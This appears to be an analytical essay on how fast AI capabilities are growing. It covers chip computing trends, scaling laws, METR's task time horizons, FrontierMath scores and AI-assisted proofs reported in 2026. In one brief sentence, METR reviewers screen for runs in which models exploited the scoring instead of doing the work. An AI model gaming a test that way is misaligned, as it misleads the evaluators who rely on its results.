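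Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It is still much faster than Moore's law, under which doubling every two years amounts to 1.4-fold growth a year. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. Manufacturers make better chips every year, but they also sell far more of them, and those sales depend on how much customers are willing to spend.

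Rising spending explains some even steeper curves. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing used to train AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, if chips got no cheaper, a company that spent $1 million on a training run would need to spend about $200 billion on one five years later.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen faster than computing power has grown. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the estimated rate, so the rate varies a lot with the test and the score. Cheaper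 chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold annual fall. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, chips account for a factor of 1.4 a year, and better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins must account for the remaining factor of 9.

Smaller models probably contribute most of that. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing law of LLMs*, measured how much ability a model has per parameter. They trained a family of small reference models, estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model on a handful of benchmarks, and divided that size by the model's actual size. A model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The highest density among openly available models doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly 11-fold a year. A model with fewer parameters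 needs proportionally fewer calculations for each word, so the growth in density is about large enough to explain the fall in cost. But a developer can also raise a small model's density by training it on text that resembles the benchmarks, without making it more able in general.

Other measures of AI progress grow far more slowly. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compared several of them over decades. Computing resources doubled roughly every two years, while the yearly output of papers and patents took about ten years to double. Results on machine-learning tests doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, according to an index that combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs. The index rises when a model beats a record or when researchers introduce a new test, so some of its growth reflects how active researchers were.

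To explain why computing grows five times as fast as papers and patents, Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of research, K is the computing available, L is the number of researchers, and A stands for their general productivity. The exponent α describes how strongly output responds to computing. Under standard economic assumptions, it equals the share of an industry's income that goes to equipment instead of wages, which is about 0.2 in research organisations. Over ten years, computing that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, and 32^0.2 is exactly 2, so output doubles once. (Growth in the number of researchers would add to this.)

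The explanation is more convincing because Douglas and Verstyuk took α from payroll data and did not adjust it to fit the history of AI. But it doesn't explain why test results improved so much faster than papers. They suggest this is because AI has taken a growing share of all computing, and cite the chipmaker Nvidia, whose revenue rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. Between 2010 and 2022, the computing used for milestone models doubled about every six months. If all the computing devoted to AI grew at that rate, output would double every 2.5 years under the same formula, close to the rate for test results.

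### How computing becomes ability

Scaling laws relate the computing that goes into a model to how well it performs. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

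loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict perfectly what someone will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer can use extra computing for a larger model, more text, or both. With the best split, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls by about 30% each time computing grows tenfold.

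Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every nine months, and so grows tenfold every two and a half years. The developer's first model has a loss 0.25 above the floor, about the same as that of the 70-billion-parameter model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula.

| Year | Computing | Log₁₀ of computing | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.18 |
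| 5 | 100 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 7.5 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.09 |

As computing grows a thousandfold, the loss above the floor falls to about a third of its initial value. Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of what remains, so the absolute gains get smaller. Whether ability rises in equal steps depends on the scale used to measure it. It does on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where the leading models' capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. If each tenfold increase in computing adds one point of capability, this developer gains one point every two and a half years. Exponential growth in computing therefore produces a straight line when capability is plotted against time on an ordinary chart.

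In *Three Observations*, Altman proposed a rule of the same form, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The main resources he named were training computation, data and the computation used to run the model, and he thought companies could keep getting predictable gains by spending more. Scaling laws have held over many tenfold increases, which supports his claim that the gains are predictable. But these laws predict how well a model guesses text, so they don't show that the logarithm of resources measures intelligence.

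Measured in METR's time horizons, the same progress would look exponential.

### METR's tasks and timings

METR's first set of 170 tasks came from three sources. The shortest 66 were single decisions from a programmer's day, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and each took people between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 tasks covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and took people from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven were open-ended research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert eight hours.

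In one task that takes people nine minutes, the model has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In another that takes nearly an hour, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR lacked reliable timings, it used experts' estimates or times from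 its own quality checks. Because the people it hired had never seen the projects before, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

Each model works inside a program that lets it run commands and see the results. METR now gives it six tries at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits the S-curve that gives the model's time horizon, putting less weight on groups of similar tasks so they don't dominate the result. To find the doubling time, it plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points.

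### Growth since 2019

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better error recovery, reasoning and tool use. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

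METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed almost the same, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

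In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3-fold |
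| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth has been faster in recent years than over the whole period. But the November figure lies between the two recent figures from January, so it doesn't show that growth is still speeding up.

People can't simply join the old and new horizons into one curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, decided the forecast was much too low. In November the longest horizon was 27 hours, which looks close to the original forecast. But going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly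 eight months, more than twice METR's figure. Most likely, the harder tasks give lower horizons for the same model, though the estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. METR would have to compare the same models on both sets of tasks to join the two curves.

WeirdML, a benchmark by the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, provides a partly independent check on the rate. Models have to write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets. Ihle converted their scores into time horizons, using a language model to estimate how long people would need for the tasks, and found a doubling time of about 4.8 months. In early 2026, WeirdML's horizons were almost four times as long as METR's, though the two have grown at fairly similar rates.

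Growth may have sped up on some measures of AI ability but not others. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on the second version of WeirdML. WeirdML doesn't let models use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have aimed less of their recent reinforcement learning at work without them. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

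Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead of METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

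The easy range can't be the cause of the later speed-up, because growth was slower across that range than above it. By METR's revised estimates, the leading horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months.

The software curve is also much steeper than the computing-power curve. The computing power of chips sold doubles in nine months. In that time, a horizon with a doubling time of 3.6 months doubles two and a half times, growing 5.7-fold. Some of this growth comes from developers improving their training methods and letting models work longer on each task. If computing power were the only cause, the horizon would have to grow as the 2.5th power of computing power.

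*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure how well models do without chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Without these steps, models such as GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The comparison with METR's results is loose because the benchmarks cover different subjects from METR's tasks. Still, the gap between doubling every year and doubling every 3.6 months on METR's tasks suggests that much of the growth in software ability comes from letting models take many steps, which uses more computing power each time they run.

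### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks on which the model starts to fail, so a model that completes nearly every task provides little data. METR (2026) reported in February that the expanded set was already nearly too easy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

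The harder tasks in the November update help with this problem, but timing people on such tasks takes a long time. If two people each attempted fifty new 32-hour tasks, they would need 3,200 hours of skilled work in total, more than all the human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' original study took.

Human timings are uncertain for shorter tasks too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats each task's length as exact and leaves out failed attempts. In the largest group of tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Many of the people who failed would probably have taken longer than those who succeeded, so leaving them out makes the tasks look too short. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or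 lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A uniform error in the timings doesn't change the slope of the line, but an error that grows with task length could. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR measured, and the newest models' horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

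### When half the time isn't enough

A model that fails half the time is useful if someone can easily tell its successes from its failures. A programmer with a good set of tests could run it four times and keep whatever works. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because models tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly. Without an easy way to check the output, an employer may have to redo much of the work to find out whether it is right.

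Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons but doubled at a similar rate. The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's S-curve, which makes the 50% horizon longer and the 80% horizon shorter. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the same model, a fivefold gap would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

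Some work needs much higher reliability, but METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon. That estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make it unreliable. Three impossible tasks in a set of 228 would keep even a perfect model's success rate below 99%.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. Most jobs involve other people, depend on knowledge of earlier work, and have goals that a program can't score.

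Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in their own tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from public software projects, horizons doubled faster than on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the time estimates for the easier fixes were too low.

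This is decent evidence that messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program.

AI companies now publish some figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps, perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate on research tasks implies a 50% horizon of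 perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

The gap looks far larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate that the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

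Some of this gap probably has little to do with ability. Naam's figures on METR's scale are extrapolations from another index. METR also made sure that a person could complete each of its tasks, while some real requests at a company are impossible for anyone. If a fifth of requests of every length are impossible or hopelessly vague, even a perfect model can't succeed on more than 80% of them. That would greatly reduce the 80% horizon and slow its growth, while affecting the 50% horizon much less. The tenfold gap at 50% is therefore better evidence of how much harder real work is, though it compares different tasks and possibly different models. Four months is also too short to show that progress on real work is generally slower.

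METR's November update included some tasks that a program can't score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report, however, that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried METR's coding and optimization tasks. Models were also improving at the tasks that are hard to score.

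Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this difference. A developer can reward a model millions of times for code that passes its tests, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The steep software curve is therefore good evidence of growth in computational intelligence in the strict sense, but there is much less evidence of growth in the ability to do the vaguer parts of a programmer's job.

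## Growth in mathematical ability, compared with software

AI models have improved at mathematics about as fast as at software, and possibly faster. Progress in both seems to have sped up around 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the most direct comparison, found that the length of math contest problems models could solve doubled about every three months, while the length of software tasks doubled about every four. The gap may not be real, because it depends heavily on guesses about how long people need for the contest problems. In 2026 models also helped prove several famous theorems, which is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any test score but doesn't help much in measuring how fast that ability grows.

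### From school contests to FrontierMath

In 2021 the best language model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of 12,500 questions from American school competitions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%. In 2024 OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. On that year's AIME, a much harder contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, solved 12%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

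By then researchers needed harder tests. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the main part of FrontierMath as 300 research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, sorts these problems into Tiers 1 to 3 and has about 50 harder problems in a separate Tier 4.

| Date | Model | Problems | Solved |
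|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Every model tested | FrontierMath at launch | Under 2% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Tiers 1 to 3 | 27% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4 | 98% |

The best score on FrontierMath as a whole reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

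Some of this rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that an Epoch AI audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that all scores rose on the corrected set. But errors can't explain most of the rise. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4 in a single run. Even if 42% of those problems were faulty and it had solved all of them once corrected, it would have scored only 55%.

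OpenAI also paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that the company had 28 of the 48 problems Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. This warrants some caution about the 98% OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*. It doesn't cast much doubt on the overall trend, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 88%.

FrontierMath can't show much further growth now that models solve nearly all of it. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that makers of new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four familiar features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes one replacement, FrontierMath Erdős, which gives up the last of these. It consists of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved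 in August 2026.

### The theorems of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, announced a stronger result in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

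OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the argument on 18 October and translated it into the proof-checking language Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

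The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for the primes below x is off by at most (√x × ln x)/(8π) for x ≥ 2,657, which is about 550 when x is one million. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November, the same day as the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

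MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, which makes the work sound like a real collaboration. Alpöge started the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved it to another where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion.

On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page paper signed by Claude, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem is about operators, which transform the vectors in a space as a matrix does. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every matrix maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional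 complex Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone, into itself. An internal Anthropic model showed that the answer is no by building an operator that doesn't.

### Why a list of theorems gives no growth rate

These results came within three months of each other, after decades in which AI had proved nothing as famous. Steady improvement could produce such a burst, as could a sudden jump in ability. Suppose the difficulty of the hardest problem a model can solve rises by one point each month. If there are two open problems within the first point, two within the second and 200 within the third, the model will solve two problems in each of the first two months and 200 in the third, even though its ability grew at a constant rate.

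Nobody has a scale of difficulty that would rule this out. Fame is a poor measure of difficulty, although headlines rely on it, as in Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Proof length is a poor measure too, as it was for Heule's colouring proof, because a five-page argument can be harder to find than one of 17 million lines. How long a problem stayed open doesn't measure difficulty either, because mathematicians may have worked far harder on some problems than on others.

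METR's time horizons are based on how long people take to finish a task, so they can't be applied to these problems, which nobody had solved. The list also leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve. The amount of effort also varies between problems. Ten thousand agents worked on Navier–Stokes, while a mathematician steered the search for the Riemann proof. If a company spends ten times as much on a problem as it did the year before and solves it, the model may not have improved.

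FrontierMath Erdős fixes two of these faults. Every model gets the same 68 problems and a fixed budget, so Epoch AI can count failures as well as successes and compare models under the same conditions. The scores will still be percentages, which have no unit of difficulty.

Mathematicians' use of AI is easier to count, and it has grown fast. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August, a doubling about every month and a half. In August, only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures depend on mathematicians' habits and willingness to disclose AI use as well as on the models' ability, since a mathematician may start using a model that has been good enough for a year.

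### METR's comparison across subjects

METR tested whether the rapid doubling it found on software tasks also occurs in other domains. It took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people would need for their tasks, and fitted the same S-curve as before to published AI scores. It also added a term for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice questions but has little effect on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a random guess is right one time in a thousand.

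Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the time horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. At that slope, doubling the time a task takes people divides the model's odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. When METR tested this method on its own software tasks, the estimated horizons were usually within 25% of the ones it had already calculated.

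| Work | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| METR's software tasks, since 2024 | 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Tesla's self-driving | 20 months | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

If the mathematics and software rates both continued, the ratio of the mathematics horizon to the software horizon would double every year. On most of the other intellectual benchmarks, including science questions and competitive programming, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Progress didn't slow on any of the benchmarks METR analysed.

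The human times behind these figures are much rougher than those in METR's software study, where hundreds of paid attempts provided most of the data. For MATH, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried 28 problems without a calculator and solved 24. For competitive programming, Kwa estimated 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on memories of practicing for job interviews. The times for science questions came from two experts per question.

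The AIME has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise by a constant factor from one question to the next, they run from just under 5 minutes to about 24. METR then divided each time by the share of good contestants who would get the question right, which it put at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. The result is the total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody solved it, which is about four hours for the last question.

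This adjustment stretches the range of task lengths from 5-fold (2.3 doublings) to almost 50-fold (5.6 doublings). The models took the same number of months to get from the easiest questions to the hardest in either case, so without the adjustment their horizon would have doubled only about every seven months, which is slower than in software.

METR had good reason to adjust the contest mathematics times, because a question that nine out of ten strong contestants get wrong is harder than its 24 minutes suggest. It didn't adjust the software times, since many people had failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise. An adjustment would probably have changed the software trend less anyway. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts in METR's software data, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The order of the two subjects therefore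 depends on a choice about contest mathematics that METR could reasonably have made differently.

The finding that driving has improved more slowly than either mathematics or software is much more certain. For Tesla's system, METR converted the average distance between disengagements, when the driver has to take over, into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways. If a system fails at random once every k minutes on average, its chance of lasting t minutes is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% when t equals k × ln 2. A car that needs the driver to take over every 100 minutes on average therefore has a horizon of 69 minutes. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Even so, errors in the human times would have to be enormous to turn a 20-month doubling time into a 3-month one.

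METR listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks it might add later. Even without human times, the scores allow a crude estimate of the doubling time. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the best models in September 2026, the odds of success on FrontierMath rose from 27:73 to 94:6, a 42-fold increase. At METR's assumed slope of 0.6, that is about six doublings in 13 months, or one every two months. Correcting the faulty problems accounts for some of the gain. If GPT-5 would have scored 45% on the corrected set, the doubling time becomes two and a half months. Both figures are shorter than METR's latest estimate for software, 3.6 months, but a slope of 1.2 would double them, making progress in mathematics about as slow as in software or slower. Nobody can tell which slope is right without timings for problems of different lengths.

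### Whether progress sped up in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a change of pace using four measures: the ECI, which is its general capability index; the logarithm of METR's time horizons; results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems; and a mathematics index. It built the mathematics index by applying the ECI's formula to models' answers to individual questions instead of their results on whole benchmarks. The questions came from the hardest part of MATH, a mock AIME, FrontierMath and a collection of recent contests.

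The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Two others were a line with a bend and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The remaining five curved upwards, listed here from least to most: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a definite date.

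A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For mathematics, it started with results up to September 2024, predicted the next six months and measured the error, then added the next result and repeated the process. The two separate lines predicted best on three of the measures, including mathematics. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

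Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether progress switched to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. These two possibilities lead to similar forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

Epoch AI later updated the ECI trend using data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, against 6 for the best non-reasoning models. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly what the reasoning trend predicted, although Epoch AI had fitted that trend to models released no later than June. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues found for converting capability into time horizons, the time horizon doubles about every 3.7 months at 14 points a year and about every 8.5 months at 6 points. The faster rate is very close to METR's estimate for software in November.

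An earlier analysis seems to contradict the idea that reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the ECI and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The 90% interval for the bend ended in August 2024, also before that release. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

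The early date probably comes from fitting a continuous line, which can bend but can't jump. In the newer analysis, the line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the other line in September 2024, and the two would meet in early February if extended backwards. To reach the higher level by September, a continuous line must therefore bend upwards months earlier, even if nothing changed until September.

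### Whether newer benchmarks created the break

The speed-up could also come from a change in the tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks those models do best. Suppose models steadily gain 5 points a year in recalling facts and 15 points a year in reasoning. An index that gives recall 80% of the weight grows by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks shift 80% of the weight to reasoning, the index grows by 13 points a year, nearly twice as fast, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

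GPT-4o and o1 were tested on the same AIME, so a change of benchmark can't explain the rise from 12% to 74%. DeepSeek's models allow a similar comparison, because the company made its reasoning model, R1, by further training its existing model, V3. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI of 133 and R1, released less than a month later, 140. Google's first reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only about one point over the ordinary version. The size of the jump varied, but the AIME and DeepSeek results are good evidence that reasoning training could produce a jump.

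A jump is easier to establish than a lasting change of pace. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster, even though METR used one set of tasks for every model and so added no new benchmarks partway through. However, the tasks came from different sources. Very short tasks distinguish the older models, while longer projects distinguish the newer ones. If small improvements raise scores more quickly on the projects, the trend could steepen at the point where the projects, rather than the short tasks, begin to distinguish the models.

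WeirdML uses one kind of task throughout and shows no break, as we would expect if the objection is right. The result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training has concentrated on work with tools, so one benchmark isn't enough to decide between the two.

A better test would be to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks published before September 2024. If the faster trend remained, new benchmarks couldn't have caused it. This would work for only a year or so after the break, because recent models score close to 100% on many of the older benchmarks. For now, the jump looks real, but the faster growth after it could be partly due to the new benchmarks. The jump may also apply to fewer kinds of tasks than the ECI suggests. When OpenAI introduced o1, people preferred an early version to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

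### Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't be used to compare growth in the two. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Epoch AI calculates a model's Math-ECI by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and finding the capability that best explains the model's mathematics scores alone. Suppose mathematics improves unusually fast, so that scores on a mathematics benchmark climb from 10% to 90% while the general index rises by only 10 points. The general index then gives that benchmark a steep slope. When Epoch AI uses this slope to calculate the Math-ECI, the same climb comes out as 10 points, so the Math-ECI doesn't show that mathematics improved faster.

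The mathematics index in the acceleration study has a similar limitation. Epoch AI scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI. Mathematics and general capability therefore both rise by 20 points between those two models, regardless of how fast each actually improved. The study used the index only to show that mathematics sped up compared with its own past, which the index can do.

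The separate indices are useful for comparing models at one moment.

| Model, September 2026 | General ECI | Math-ECI | SWE-ECI (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, although OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra's mathematics score was 6 points above its software score, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. This gap means that Astra compares better with other models in mathematics than in software, not that it is better at mathematics in any absolute sense.

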